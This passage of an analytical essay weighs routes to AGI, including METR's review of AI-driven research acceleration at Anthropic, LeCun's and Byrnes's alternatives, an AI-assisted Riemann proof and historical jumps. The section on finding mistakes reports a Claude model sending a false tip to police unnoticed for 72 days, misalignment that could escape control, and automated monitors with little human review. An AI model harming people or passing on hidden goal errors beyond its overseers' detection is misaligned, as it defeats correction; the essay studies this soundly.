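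Results are much worse on open-ended questions. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing credits and full web access to write a paper worthy of such a conference. The original authors then reviewed the result.

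They chose these reviewers because ordinary peer review is erratic. When NeurIPS reviewed the same submissions twice, about half of the accepted papers would have failed the second time. In this case, the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, and they proposed directions close to those the original authors had taken. They dropped these directions after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents had given up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Their automatic reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with hours left and more than half their model budget unspent.

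Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. Repeating one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model, but stronger models have appeared since. The more lasting finding may be that the agents didn't persist with good ideas and had trouble abandoning bad ones. A test that scores every attempt immediately doesn't reveal either fault.

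Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two members of the team, write in their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they expect AI to speed up narrow work such as making models more efficient, but doubt that improvement on easily checked tasks will lead to explosive progress. They acknowledge that their known scepticism could influence their research, and say they recruited collaborators with different views.

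### Is research actually getting faster?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that the loop has begun to affect the overall pace. After spending eleven weeks with internal data and interviewing about 15 key staff, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the rate had risen 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

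METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, Anthropic would be advancing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. The people METR interviewed said that AI mainly assists researchers and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

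The doubling warrants caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up research.

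Employees' estimates are far higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, and in May METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. Still, the estimate could be roughly right and consistent with a doubling. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast.

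Google DeepMind's October report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research and rated the risk as low for now, based partly on a survey of 12 senior staff. The company's internal index, built from 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in pace was not statistically significant. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and compute.

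The company's leaders have sounded more excited. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in October that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on self-improvement, wrote that Argon was built into its own evolution, according to the iXBT article. These remarks don't strictly contradict the report, because a model can help with most of the work on its successor before the effect is large enough to stand out from month-to-month variation. The 30% speed-up may also be real, since failing to detect a modest speed-up doesn't rule one out, and it would match the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. But executives have an interest in describing their product as self-improving, so the index deserves more weight than their remarks.

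A hypothetical project shows how these findings can all be true together. Suppose it takes 100 days: 60 for writing code and analysing data, 30 for waiting on experiments and 10 for deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 46 days, so research goes 2.2 times as fast. AI writes nearly all the code and may lead a good share of the tasks, but it contributes no original ideas. A laboratory that mainly runs long experiments would gain much less from the same AI.

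The agents' failure at open-ended research is therefore weaker evidence against the loop than it seems. It is evidence against an automated researcher, which an explosion probably requires, but Anthropic's pace appears to have doubled without one. In the made-up project, the next doubling would be harder because waiting and deciding now take 40 of the 46 days. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

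### Less time to find mistakes

As the loop speeds up, people have less time to notice and correct an error before much stronger systems are in use. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that Claude had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. On the growth curve with p = 1.5, the first doubling of capability takes seven months, so a fault hidden for 72 days would last through about a third of it. The fifth doubling takes less than two months, so capability would more than double before anyone found the fault. Halving the detection time would delay this problem by only two doublings, because the doubling time halves every two doublings.

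A model that writes training code, produces data or evaluates results for its successor can also pass on hidden errors, including errors in its goals. Anthropic's account of full self-improvement, as quoted by The Decoder, describes rare cases of misalignment "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". People who correct a product in use can compare it with what they wanted, but in a fast research loop, systems with the same faults would increasingly make that comparison.

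People already review very little of what AI agents do at Anthropic. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks their actions before they take effect. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reach a person. More agents would make human review even rarer unless Anthropic hired more reviewers. Human review also slows AI research, so a company under pressure to go faster has a reason to cut back on one of its main safeguards.

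Outsiders learn about any acceleration later than the company does. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how much research was speeding up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* therefore puts visibility into the automation of AI research first among its recommendations to governments. However, McCandlish defended the report's redactions partly on the grounds that fully disclosing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

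## Searching for a method not yet known

On the exploratory path, nobody knows which research direction is useful, and faster research brings AGI closer only if some of it goes in that direction. If researchers knew exactly which piece was missing, a company could hire people to build it, and the work would look much like the scaling path. Because they don't know, different groups have to try different things. Most of these attempts fail, and the one that succeeds may look unpromising for years.

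### Extending the paradigm or replacing it

Genewein and colleagues call a change to the present paradigm an evolution if many researchers already work on it with frontier models, and a shift if it is more drastic. They expect shifts mainly when evolutions stop yielding improvements. Although they consider shifts nearly impossible to predict, they suggest some candidates, including networks that communicate in brief pulses, as brain cells do, and pretraining by reinforcement learning instead of text prediction.

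This definition combines two tests that can conflict: how many people work on a method and how much it changes the present paradigm. Continual learning counts as an evolution because so many researchers work on it. But Genewein and colleagues describe freezing a model's weights after training as part of the present paradigm. A model can keep notes and look them up later with its weights frozen, but one that changes its own weights after each day's work departs from the paradigm. Its developers also have to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills.

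The paper lists explicit world models, which are models of how an environment behaves, among the possible shifts, and better internal world models among the evolutions. It also classes Mamba and S4 as evolutions, although they are new architectures. The computation they need grows in proportion to the length of a text, while the computation for a transformer's central operation grows with the square of the length.

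A method can move from one class to the other as its popularity changes. The transformer was one team's new architecture in 2017 and became the industry standard a few years later. This makes the claim that "AGI needs a paradigm shift" hard to check. A more useful question is how much of the existing investment a proposal would keep. Note-keeping preserves all of it. Continual weight updates keep the trained model but change how a company runs and tests it. The best-known rival to language models would keep the chips and the general technique of training large networks, but replace most of the rest.

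### LeCun's world models

That rival comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping develop deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that he sees "a requirement for new paradigms" and calls the present field a monoculture. In June he conceded that better language models might be one path, though a slow one. By September his position had hardened, and he told an audience in Paris that they are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). He accepts that language models are good at writing code.

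His main technical complaint is that the way language models predict text does not carry over to video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there is a fixed list of them. The possible next frames of a video are too numerous to list, and much of what distinguishes them, such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree, is unpredictable and unimportant.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what comes next instead of every detail. It has two main parts. An encoder, E, turns an observation into a list of numbers called a representation. A predictor, P, takes the representation of the present observation, x, together with an action, a, and forecasts the representation of the next observation, y. Training reduces the squared distance between the forecast and the representation of what really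 happened:

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can omit the leaves and keep the approaching car because the error is measured between representations, not images. It could also give every observation the same representation, which would make the error zero without the system learning anything, so developers add a rule that keeps the representations varied. To choose an action, the system uses the predictor to forecast the outcomes of many action sequences and picks the sequence with the best forecast.

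The design is sensible, but LeCun has not yet shown that it leads to general intelligence. fchaubard's *Shots on Goal*, a personal survey of a dozen proposed routes to AGI, notes that researchers are still working out how JEPA compares with frontier language models, and that long tasks with tools remain difficult for it. The survey also declared the pure scaling route dead after the disappointing launch of GPT-5. The best score on Epoch AI's index has since risen from 150 to 174, partly through methods the survey had counted as part of that route.

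LeCun also argues that a four-year-old has seen more of the world than the largest chatbot can learn from all the text online, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. But children born blind take in far less visual data and still learn to speak and reason, so the way people learn may matter more than how much they see.

### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever thinks the problem is how models learn. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, carrying over much less of what they have learned to situations that differ from their training.

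Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second to have the better career. Models are like the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. Sutskever suspects that developers also choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind. That would help explain why a model with excellent scores can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

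People learn mathematics and programming from few examples, though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever concludes that people probably have a better general learning method, which a machine could have too. He accepts that evolution explains why people learn quickly in sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. His argument is a good reason to think that a better method exists, but it gives little idea of how hard it is to find. Sutskever says he has opinions about what the method is but can't discuss them. He also concedes that brain cells may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make people harder to match.

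He divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, when people tried many things, and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, when they scaled up one recipe. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he expects a return to the age of research, "just with big computers".

The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster about three months after the interview, so pretraining had more room to improve than his remarks suggested. But the company credited long-term research as well as compute, and models still struggled to improve at Epoch AI's board game with practice. Sutskever's two ages are also hard to separate. He said that if someone finds a whole new way of training models, it becomes unclear whether to call that scaling or a better use of resources.

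### The Riemann proof

The most impressive evidence against the critics came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent programs had checked it, and two more programs had confirmed that it proves exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

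Few people expected this so soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that a proof with AI help might come in 2050. In March he said it would almost certainly take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. OpenAI had already solved another of the seven Millennium problems in September, the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

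The proof directly concerns one of the critics' premises, that errors build up in a system that writes one token at a time. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* describes this as a fundamental weakness of language models. If each token has an independent chance e of a mistake that can't be repaired, the chance of n correct tokens is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of writing 1,000 tokens without a mistake is 37%, and the chance of writing 10,000 is less than one in 20,000.

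By the same formula, even one fatal mistake per million lines would give about a one in 24 million chance of completing a 17-million-line proof. Claude and Alpöge completed one because Lean detects mistakes and the model can try again. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't prevent very long, correct work if something reliable can check it. The premise is still largely convincing where there is no such check, as in legal strategy or management.

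Claude's proof contradicts the simple form of another premise, that a system trained to imitate human text can't get far beyond what people already know, because no text contained the proof for Claude to imitate. If Tao was right about what a proof would take, it may also refute the more careful claim that the model can combine known ideas but not invent deep new ones. But mathematicians have to understand the proof first, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it would fill about 60,000 pages if written out.

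Critics also point to the help Claude had. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, notes that an exceptional mathematician guided the work over months, and that people spent years building Mathlib, which contains over two million lines. Medicine and business have nothing like Mathlib. The point about Mathlib is stronger than the one about guidance, since Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

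The proof barely affects the premise about slow learning, because it doesn't show how many examples or attempts Claude needed to become so good at mathematics. It also isn't evidence about physical skill. LeCun made both points two days later, in a post quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He wrote that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, yet billions of hours of data have not produced a car that can drive itself anywhere. Readers answered that the teenager has 17 years of earlier experience and that driverless cars already carry paying customers. They had no equally good answer to his other example, that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

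A model that learns slowly could still help to find a method that learns fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the techniques behind the proof should generalise to anything that can definitely be tested, including making AI better. Researchers can at least roughly test a new training method on small networks, so language models might help find the method that replaces them. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied dropped promising research directions after crude tests on small datasets, and a new paradigm could easily fail such a test.

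### Mazes and stepping stones

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that dropping ideas which don't seem to lead towards the goal is a mistake in any ambitious search. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they hypothesize that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". The intermediate steps, which they call stepping stones, seldom resemble the goal. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they give the example of rock and roll, which grew out of jazz and blues although nobody in the early twentieth century was aiming for it. Similarly, AI relies on graphics cards, which were designed to improve video games, and on the transformer, which came from a team working on translation.

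They tested the idea with simulated robots in mazes. An evolutionary algorithm creates many small control programs, lets each steer a robot, and makes altered copies of the best ones. The ordinary version rewards robots for finishing close to the goal. The mazes contain dead ends that come near the goal without reaching it, so this reward leads robots into them, and getting out requires accepting a worse score for a while. Novelty search ignores the goal until a robot happens to reach it. It rewards robots for finishing far from where earlier robots finished, so finishing in a known dead end soon brings no reward.

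Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, found that novelty search did significantly better, both in the mazes and at getting a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Later repeats by other researchers give a clearer idea of when this happens:

| Test | Search for the goal | Novelty search |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 2022 repeat | About half as fast | Fast |
| Hard maze, 2017 repeat | Well under 61 of 100 runs | 93 of 100 runs |
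| Very hard maze, 2017 repeat | 0 of 100 runs | 85 of 100 runs |

The 2017 figures come from *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, and the 2022 result comes from *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*. Rewarding closeness to the goal is more misleading in harder mazes. But novelty search also has limits. On the hardest map in the 2022 tests, it succeeded in only 14 of 50 runs. It also benefits from the maze's walls, which limit the number of new places to go. Research has no comparable limit, so a search for new ideas can keep finding useless ones.

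The obvious objection is that AI researchers have more to guide them than a robot that knows only its distance from the goal. They can measure loss and test scores at every step, study the brain, and notice when a whole line of work has stalled. A person looking at a maze from above can see the way through. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), which let people choose the promising robots, acknowledged that critics would call this an unfair advantage. No one has such a view of AI research, but an expert's sense of direction may still be much better than the robot's.

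The signposts could also mislead in the same way as the mazes. A new method usually starts out worse than a mature one, so a company that judges every project by its benchmark scores tends to abandon new methods early. LeCun describes the big laboratories as stuck in a trench, because any that leaves the dominant approach risks falling behind.

AlexNet won a public contest by a wide margin, so researchers could recognize the advance at once from an ordinary test score. The transformer's designers could measure their success in better translations. These measurements worked because the researchers had modest goals, which is compatible with Stanley and Lehman's hypothesis about ambitious ones. This suggests that a funder looking for the next paradigm should back many groups with different modest aims and be wary of ranking them by how close each seems to AGI.

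### How long until the next paradigm

Even someone who is certain that language models can't become AGI needs an estimate of how long the search will take. The blogger Scott Alexander offers one in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a paradigm is T years old, the chance that the next arrives within t years is

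t / (T + t)

The formula follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the paradigm's life, which gives a 25% chance that we are in its last quarter. If a nine-year-old paradigm is in its last quarter, it has at most three years left. Alexander dates language models and transformers to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010, which gives T = 9 and T = 16. Reasoning models date from 2024, which gives T = 2.

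| Chance of a comparable advance within | Like reasoning models (T = 2) | Like the transformer (T = 9) | Like deep learning (T = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 60% | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 71% | 36% | 24% |
| 9 years | 82% | 50% | 36% |
| 27 years | 93% | 75% | 63% |

Alexander concludes that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should give it a 25% chance of appearing within three to five years, about when believers in language models expect AGI. The columns show that such forecasts depend heavily on the size of the missing advance, which the critics rarely specify.

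The assumption of a random moment is questionable because people are asking about the next paradigm at a time of enormous investment in the present one, which could hasten or delay its replacement. An alternative is to assume a constant rate of discovery. Alexander's list dates the multi-layer network to 1967, deep learning to 43 years later, and the transformer to seven years after that. The average gap of 25 years gives an 11% chance of another such advance within three years and a 30% chance within nine. If only the seven-year gap is relevant, the chances are 35% and 72%. The formula's answers fall in between, which is reassuring, but two gaps are hardly enough to fit any model.

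Alexander thinks the formula is too slow, because AI has far more researchers than before and AI systems will soon do research too. If research effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so, and the next paradigm takes as much total effort as has been spent since then, it would arrive in 2.7 years instead of nine. But most of the added effort goes into language models, and if LeCun is right about the monoculture, the effort spent on other approaches may have grown much less.

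Once a paradigm is found, it also takes time to make it work. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. Alexander answers that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that the data centres now exist. That's plausible for a method that suits today's chips. But multi-layer networks existed for decades before there was enough data and computing power for them, and an equally early version of the next paradigm may already be in an obscure paper. If AGI needs two new paradigms in succession, the formula only estimates when the first will arrive.

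He also argues, independently of the formula, that laboratories have little reason to risk a new paradigm while scaling the old one still improves results. Once those improvements stop, they will try the proposals they already have, and scaling will continue from where it left off. On this view, extrapolating present trends works even if language models never reach AGI. This holds only if a suitable proposal is ready when needed and the new method starts at roughly the level the old one had reached.

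### Byrnes's sudden arrival

Steven Byrnes expects the new method to start out much less capable than existing methods and then overtake them all very quickly. In his 2025 scenario, the human brain runs on a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody yet understands, and researchers who found it could use it to build AGI. He points out that the brain's design has to fit into a small genome, that evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans, and that the same brain went on to invent farming, science and rockets.

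Byrnes guesses that such a system could learn from scratch to human level with at most a thousandth of the compute that trained GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. Ten Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, could perform that many operations in about two months. Tens of thousands of groups could afford such a training run, so regulators who monitor only giant data centres would miss most of them.

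He also expects very little warning. Language models reach a useful level easily by imitating people, while a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. It would look like a toy for most of its development and attract attention only when it could do things that language models can't. Byrnes thinks getting from there to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research. He expects the system to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and mainly expects this to happen before anyone has deployed it widely. He guesses that the method itself is probably 5 to 25 years away.

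Other researchers reply that a new method would at first be weak and inefficient. Someone would run that early version at large scale long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, and would probably combine it with language models, so progress would stay fairly continuous. Suppose the first version needs a thousand times more compute than the mature one, which is as much as GPT-4 took and rules out most small groups. If algorithms improve threefold a year, cutting the compute a thousandfold would take more than six years, and at sixfold a year it would take almost four.

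Byrnes doubts that combining the new learning algorithm with imitation would help. If the algorithm is what matters, imitation might even interfere with it. His critics answer that evolution built the brain through changes that were each useful at the time, so partial versions should be useful too. But people who copy a brain needn't follow evolution's order, so their partial versions may not work, just as a steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place.

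AlexNet and the transformer took little compute to develop. Sutskever estimates that even the 64 chips used in the transformer's largest experiments equal only about two of today's. Small groups can therefore find important methods, as Byrnes expects. But neither discovery led straight to general ability, and the transformer needed years of scaling and further research. Sutskever accepts that more compute helps a developer build the best system, particularly when everyone uses the same paradigm.

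As I read the numbers, the reply makes it unlikely that someone will build a superintelligence in a basement, but only if the early versions really are so wasteful. It does less to rule out a jump at a large company. The biggest developers can already afford several times GPT-4's training compute, so they could scale up a promising new method at once instead of waiting for chips. One of Byrnes's critics estimates that Go programs needed 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled human level to well beyond the best player. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, as it has recently, an increase of that size would take two and a half to four years, but a company with enough spare chips could achieve much of it in months.

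Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a valuable problem can stay unsolved for a long time and still have a simple answer. He wrote that he didn't know whether companies could have solved it by spending billions of dollars. A company that had spent billions on AI later solved it, with an enormous proof and a large, complicated method. This favours his critics, though one case in mathematics can't settle how general intelligence works.

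### Money for new laboratories

Investors are now funding the search on a large scale, much of it at research start-ups known as neolabs. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* describes them as companies that put long-term research and new models ahead of profit. It reports that many top researchers believe today's language models have reached a dead end, though the big AI companies dispute this.

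Singh reports that the 29 neolabs in The Economist's count raised $23 billion, but fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. The investment firm Leonis Capital counts 119 since 2024, with $94.3 billion, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Both counts average about $790 million per laboratory, so the fourfold difference in totals seems to come mainly from which companies each one includes.

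Only part of this money funds work that would count as a paradigm shift. AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, clearly qualifies. Flapping Airplanes wants to train models with much less data and compute. It raised $180 million in January and another $1 billion in the autumn, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. Others are further from the exploratory path. Reflection AI raised $2 billion to build an open-source model, and Periodic Labs wants to automate scientific research.

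The sums are also weak evidence that a new method is close. Leonis Capital compares the pricing of neolabs to an auction for researchers who leave the big companies, in which a famous founder and rival bidders can raise the price even if the lab has no results. Investors in a neolab may wait years for a test comparable to the clinical trials that raise or lower a drug company's value.

Sutskever complained in 2025 that the field had more companies than ideas, because everyone was scaling the same recipe. The neolabs have increased the number of companies, but outsiders can't easily tell how many ideas they have added, since only slightly more than half of the laboratories in The Economist's survey had published any code, and much of that was for research demonstrations.

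## What evidence would tell the paths apart

Investors can fund every path at once, but a government or laboratory with a single safety budget has to judge which path research is following. Each path implies testable predictions, though people outside the laboratories cannot always test them.

| Path | What should happen if the picture is right | Evidence to have before acting on it | Who has the evidence |
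|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling path | Ability rises at a steady rate with effective compute, and the remaining weaknesses shrink | Test scores and compute estimates over several years, compared with earlier forecasts | Mostly public |
| Iterative path | Faults show up in weak systems first, and corrected faults stay rare in stronger ones | Honest incident records, with the dates when each fault began and when staff found it | Developers, who decide what to publish |
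| Self-improvement loop | Research speeds up by more than extra staff and compute can explain | Pace of research, compute for experiments, and the share of tasks that AI leads | Laboratories |
| Exploratory path | Some weaknesses persist at any scale until a new method removes them | Repeated tests of those weaknesses, and early results from unusual methods | Scattered, with little warning |

The scaling path is the easiest to check from outside. Genewein and colleagues consider growth in compute easier to forecast than what the compute will achieve, but anyone can extend the trend in Epoch AI's capability index and see whether new scores match it. Even if the scores match, public data won't show whether more chips, a new training method or AI researchers kept the trend going.

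On the iterative path, developers have to find a fault before much stronger systems are in use, so the dates when a fault occurred and when it was found are more useful evidence than a count of incidents. A rising count can mean worse models or better detection, because a laboratory that searches its logs thoroughly will report more faults than one that barely looks. Outsiders know how long the false murder tip went unnoticed only because Anthropic disclosed both dates.

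Almost all the evidence about the loop in which AI automates AI research comes from inside AI laboratories. Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking how far this automation has gone, a modest step that they think could greatly improve forecasts. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best example of such tracking so far, even though the company redacted parts of it.

On the exploratory path, observers can watch for weaknesses that don't shrink as models grow, but they may get no other warning. If the new method arrives as suddenly as Byrnes expects, a government that waits for proof will have little time to act on it.

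### Why most observations settle little

Bayes' rule gives the change in belief that an observation justifies. For two rival claims, A and B, it is

odds after = odds before × P(observation if A) / P(observation if B)

where the odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of B. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose someone starts at even odds and sees a result that had a probability of 0.6 if A is true and 0.5 if B is true. Their belief in A should rise from 50% to about 55%. If the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.03, it should rise to about 91%.

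Thirteen independent results of the weaker kind would shift belief as much as one of the stronger kind. Benchmark records are far from independent, since developers build each model on the last and learn from one another. Failing to see the stronger result is only weak evidence against A, because the result had only a 30% chance of appearing even if A is true. Its absence lowers belief in A from 50% to about 42%.

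The calculation requires claims that exclude each other, and the four paths are not mutually exclusive. It makes more sense to compare answers to a single question, such as whether known methods are enough for AGI or at least one new method is needed.

Most AI news is of the weaker kind. A new benchmark record, a large funding round or an executive's remark that models help to build their successors is nearly as likely under one answer as under the other. A few possible observations would be much more informative:

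- A developer scales up an existing recipe without changing it, and the model begins to improve at Epoch AI's board game as quickly as a person does. This would be surprising if learning from experience needs a new method.
- A small group trains a new kind of model on a thousandth of the usual data, and it matches the best language models on unfamiliar tasks. That would strongly favour the exploratory path.
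- A laboratory's pace of progress doubles twice more while its staff and its compute for experiments hardly grow. Few explanations other than the loop would remain.
- A developer corrects a serious fault, and outside investigators find that it stays rare in real use through the next three, stronger models. This would support the premise that lessons carry over.

METR's findings at Anthropic already favour the loop, while Claude's recurring faults are evidence against the idea that lessons carry over. Making the first observation on the list would require a laboratory's cooperation, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has changed its recipe.

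People also have to state their probabilities before the result is known, because afterwards it is easy to decide that their view had allowed for it. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how to do this. In it, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) estimated how much AI progress would speed up given various hypothetical results. Eighteen people are too few for reliable estimates, but the same questions could show which results would change people's minds and which ones two sides would interpret differently.

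### Jumps in past technologies

History gives a rough idea of how often to expect a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. In their example, a technology that has been gaining two units a year goes from 600 units to 800 in five years. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump substantial if it was at least ten years and large if it was at least a hundred. They called it robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point was well outside it.

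*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 substantial jumps across 38 trends, produced by 63 events. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends had at least one such jump. The ten events include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first intercontinental missile and the first nuclear weapons. Those weapons had about 4,500 times the explosive power of the same weight of TNT, while the best earlier explosives had about twice.

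The 32% is too high for an ordinary technology because the researchers were looking for jumps when they chose their cases, and they treat their figures as a loose upper bound (AI Impacts, 2019). They collected about 90 suggestions through Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and a bounty, and by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They had not finished with around 50 of these. Another count found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those survived a stricter check, the share would be 8%.

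Even with a perfect sample, the rate of large jumps would depend on whether it is measured per year or per data point. In the AI Impacts data, an average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump in any given year, but 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. For a trend that gains ten data points a year, the 1.4% rate implies a chance of about 13% a year. AI has many new results a year, so the choice between these two rates matters more than any correction for selection bias.

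Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a substantial jump. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in the ImageNet contest, and that trend covered just two years. The study's threshold of ten years of progress is very high for a field as fast as AI. Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 48 points more than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, which is less than three and a half years of progress at the recent rate. If a laboratory had made that whole gain overnight, the study would not have counted it as even a moderate discontinuity.

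A jump also doesn't show which path produced it. Nuclear weapons depended on newly discovered physics, as a supporter of the exploratory path might expect. But when the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, caused a jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, it came from steady refinement of aeroplanes. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was already about as fast as the record-holding ocean liner of 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. By the time aeroplanes could cross the ocean, they were about four times as fast as the best liners.

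AI could cause a similar jump in the labour market. If a job requires ten skills and a model has nine, employers may still need a person until the tenth becomes good enough. Steady scaling could then replace many workers quickly. Someone who tracked each skill separately would have a fair chance of predicting this. Grace makes the same point about missiles, which have to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic on a ballistic path. Someone who tracked the range of rockets could have predicted the jump in speed.

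Grace also found that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate. In 14 of these, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, not a return to the earlier trend.

Some critics doubt that a smooth trend on a specialist's chart matters much, because a government that has never seen the chart may be just as unprepared for a gradual change as for a sudden one. This is a fair objection to using the study as reassurance. It weakens the study less as evidence about research, where the specialists' chart is the right one to consult.

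### Maps drawn in advance

A map of the possible routes to AGI could make it easier to tell which one AI research is following. If only one route passed through a certain technology, the arrival of that technology would be good evidence for that route. Researchers have tried to draw such a map at least twice.

Thirteen experts met in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009 to write a roadmap. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, published the result, which contains seven milestones:

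- learning to play unfamiliar video games;
- learning in a preschool, through a robot or a virtual character;
- completing a school reading course;
- understanding stories and scenes;
- learning alongside pupils in a high school;
- making coffee in a stranger's house, a test suggested by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak;
- doing most of the jobs that people do for pay.

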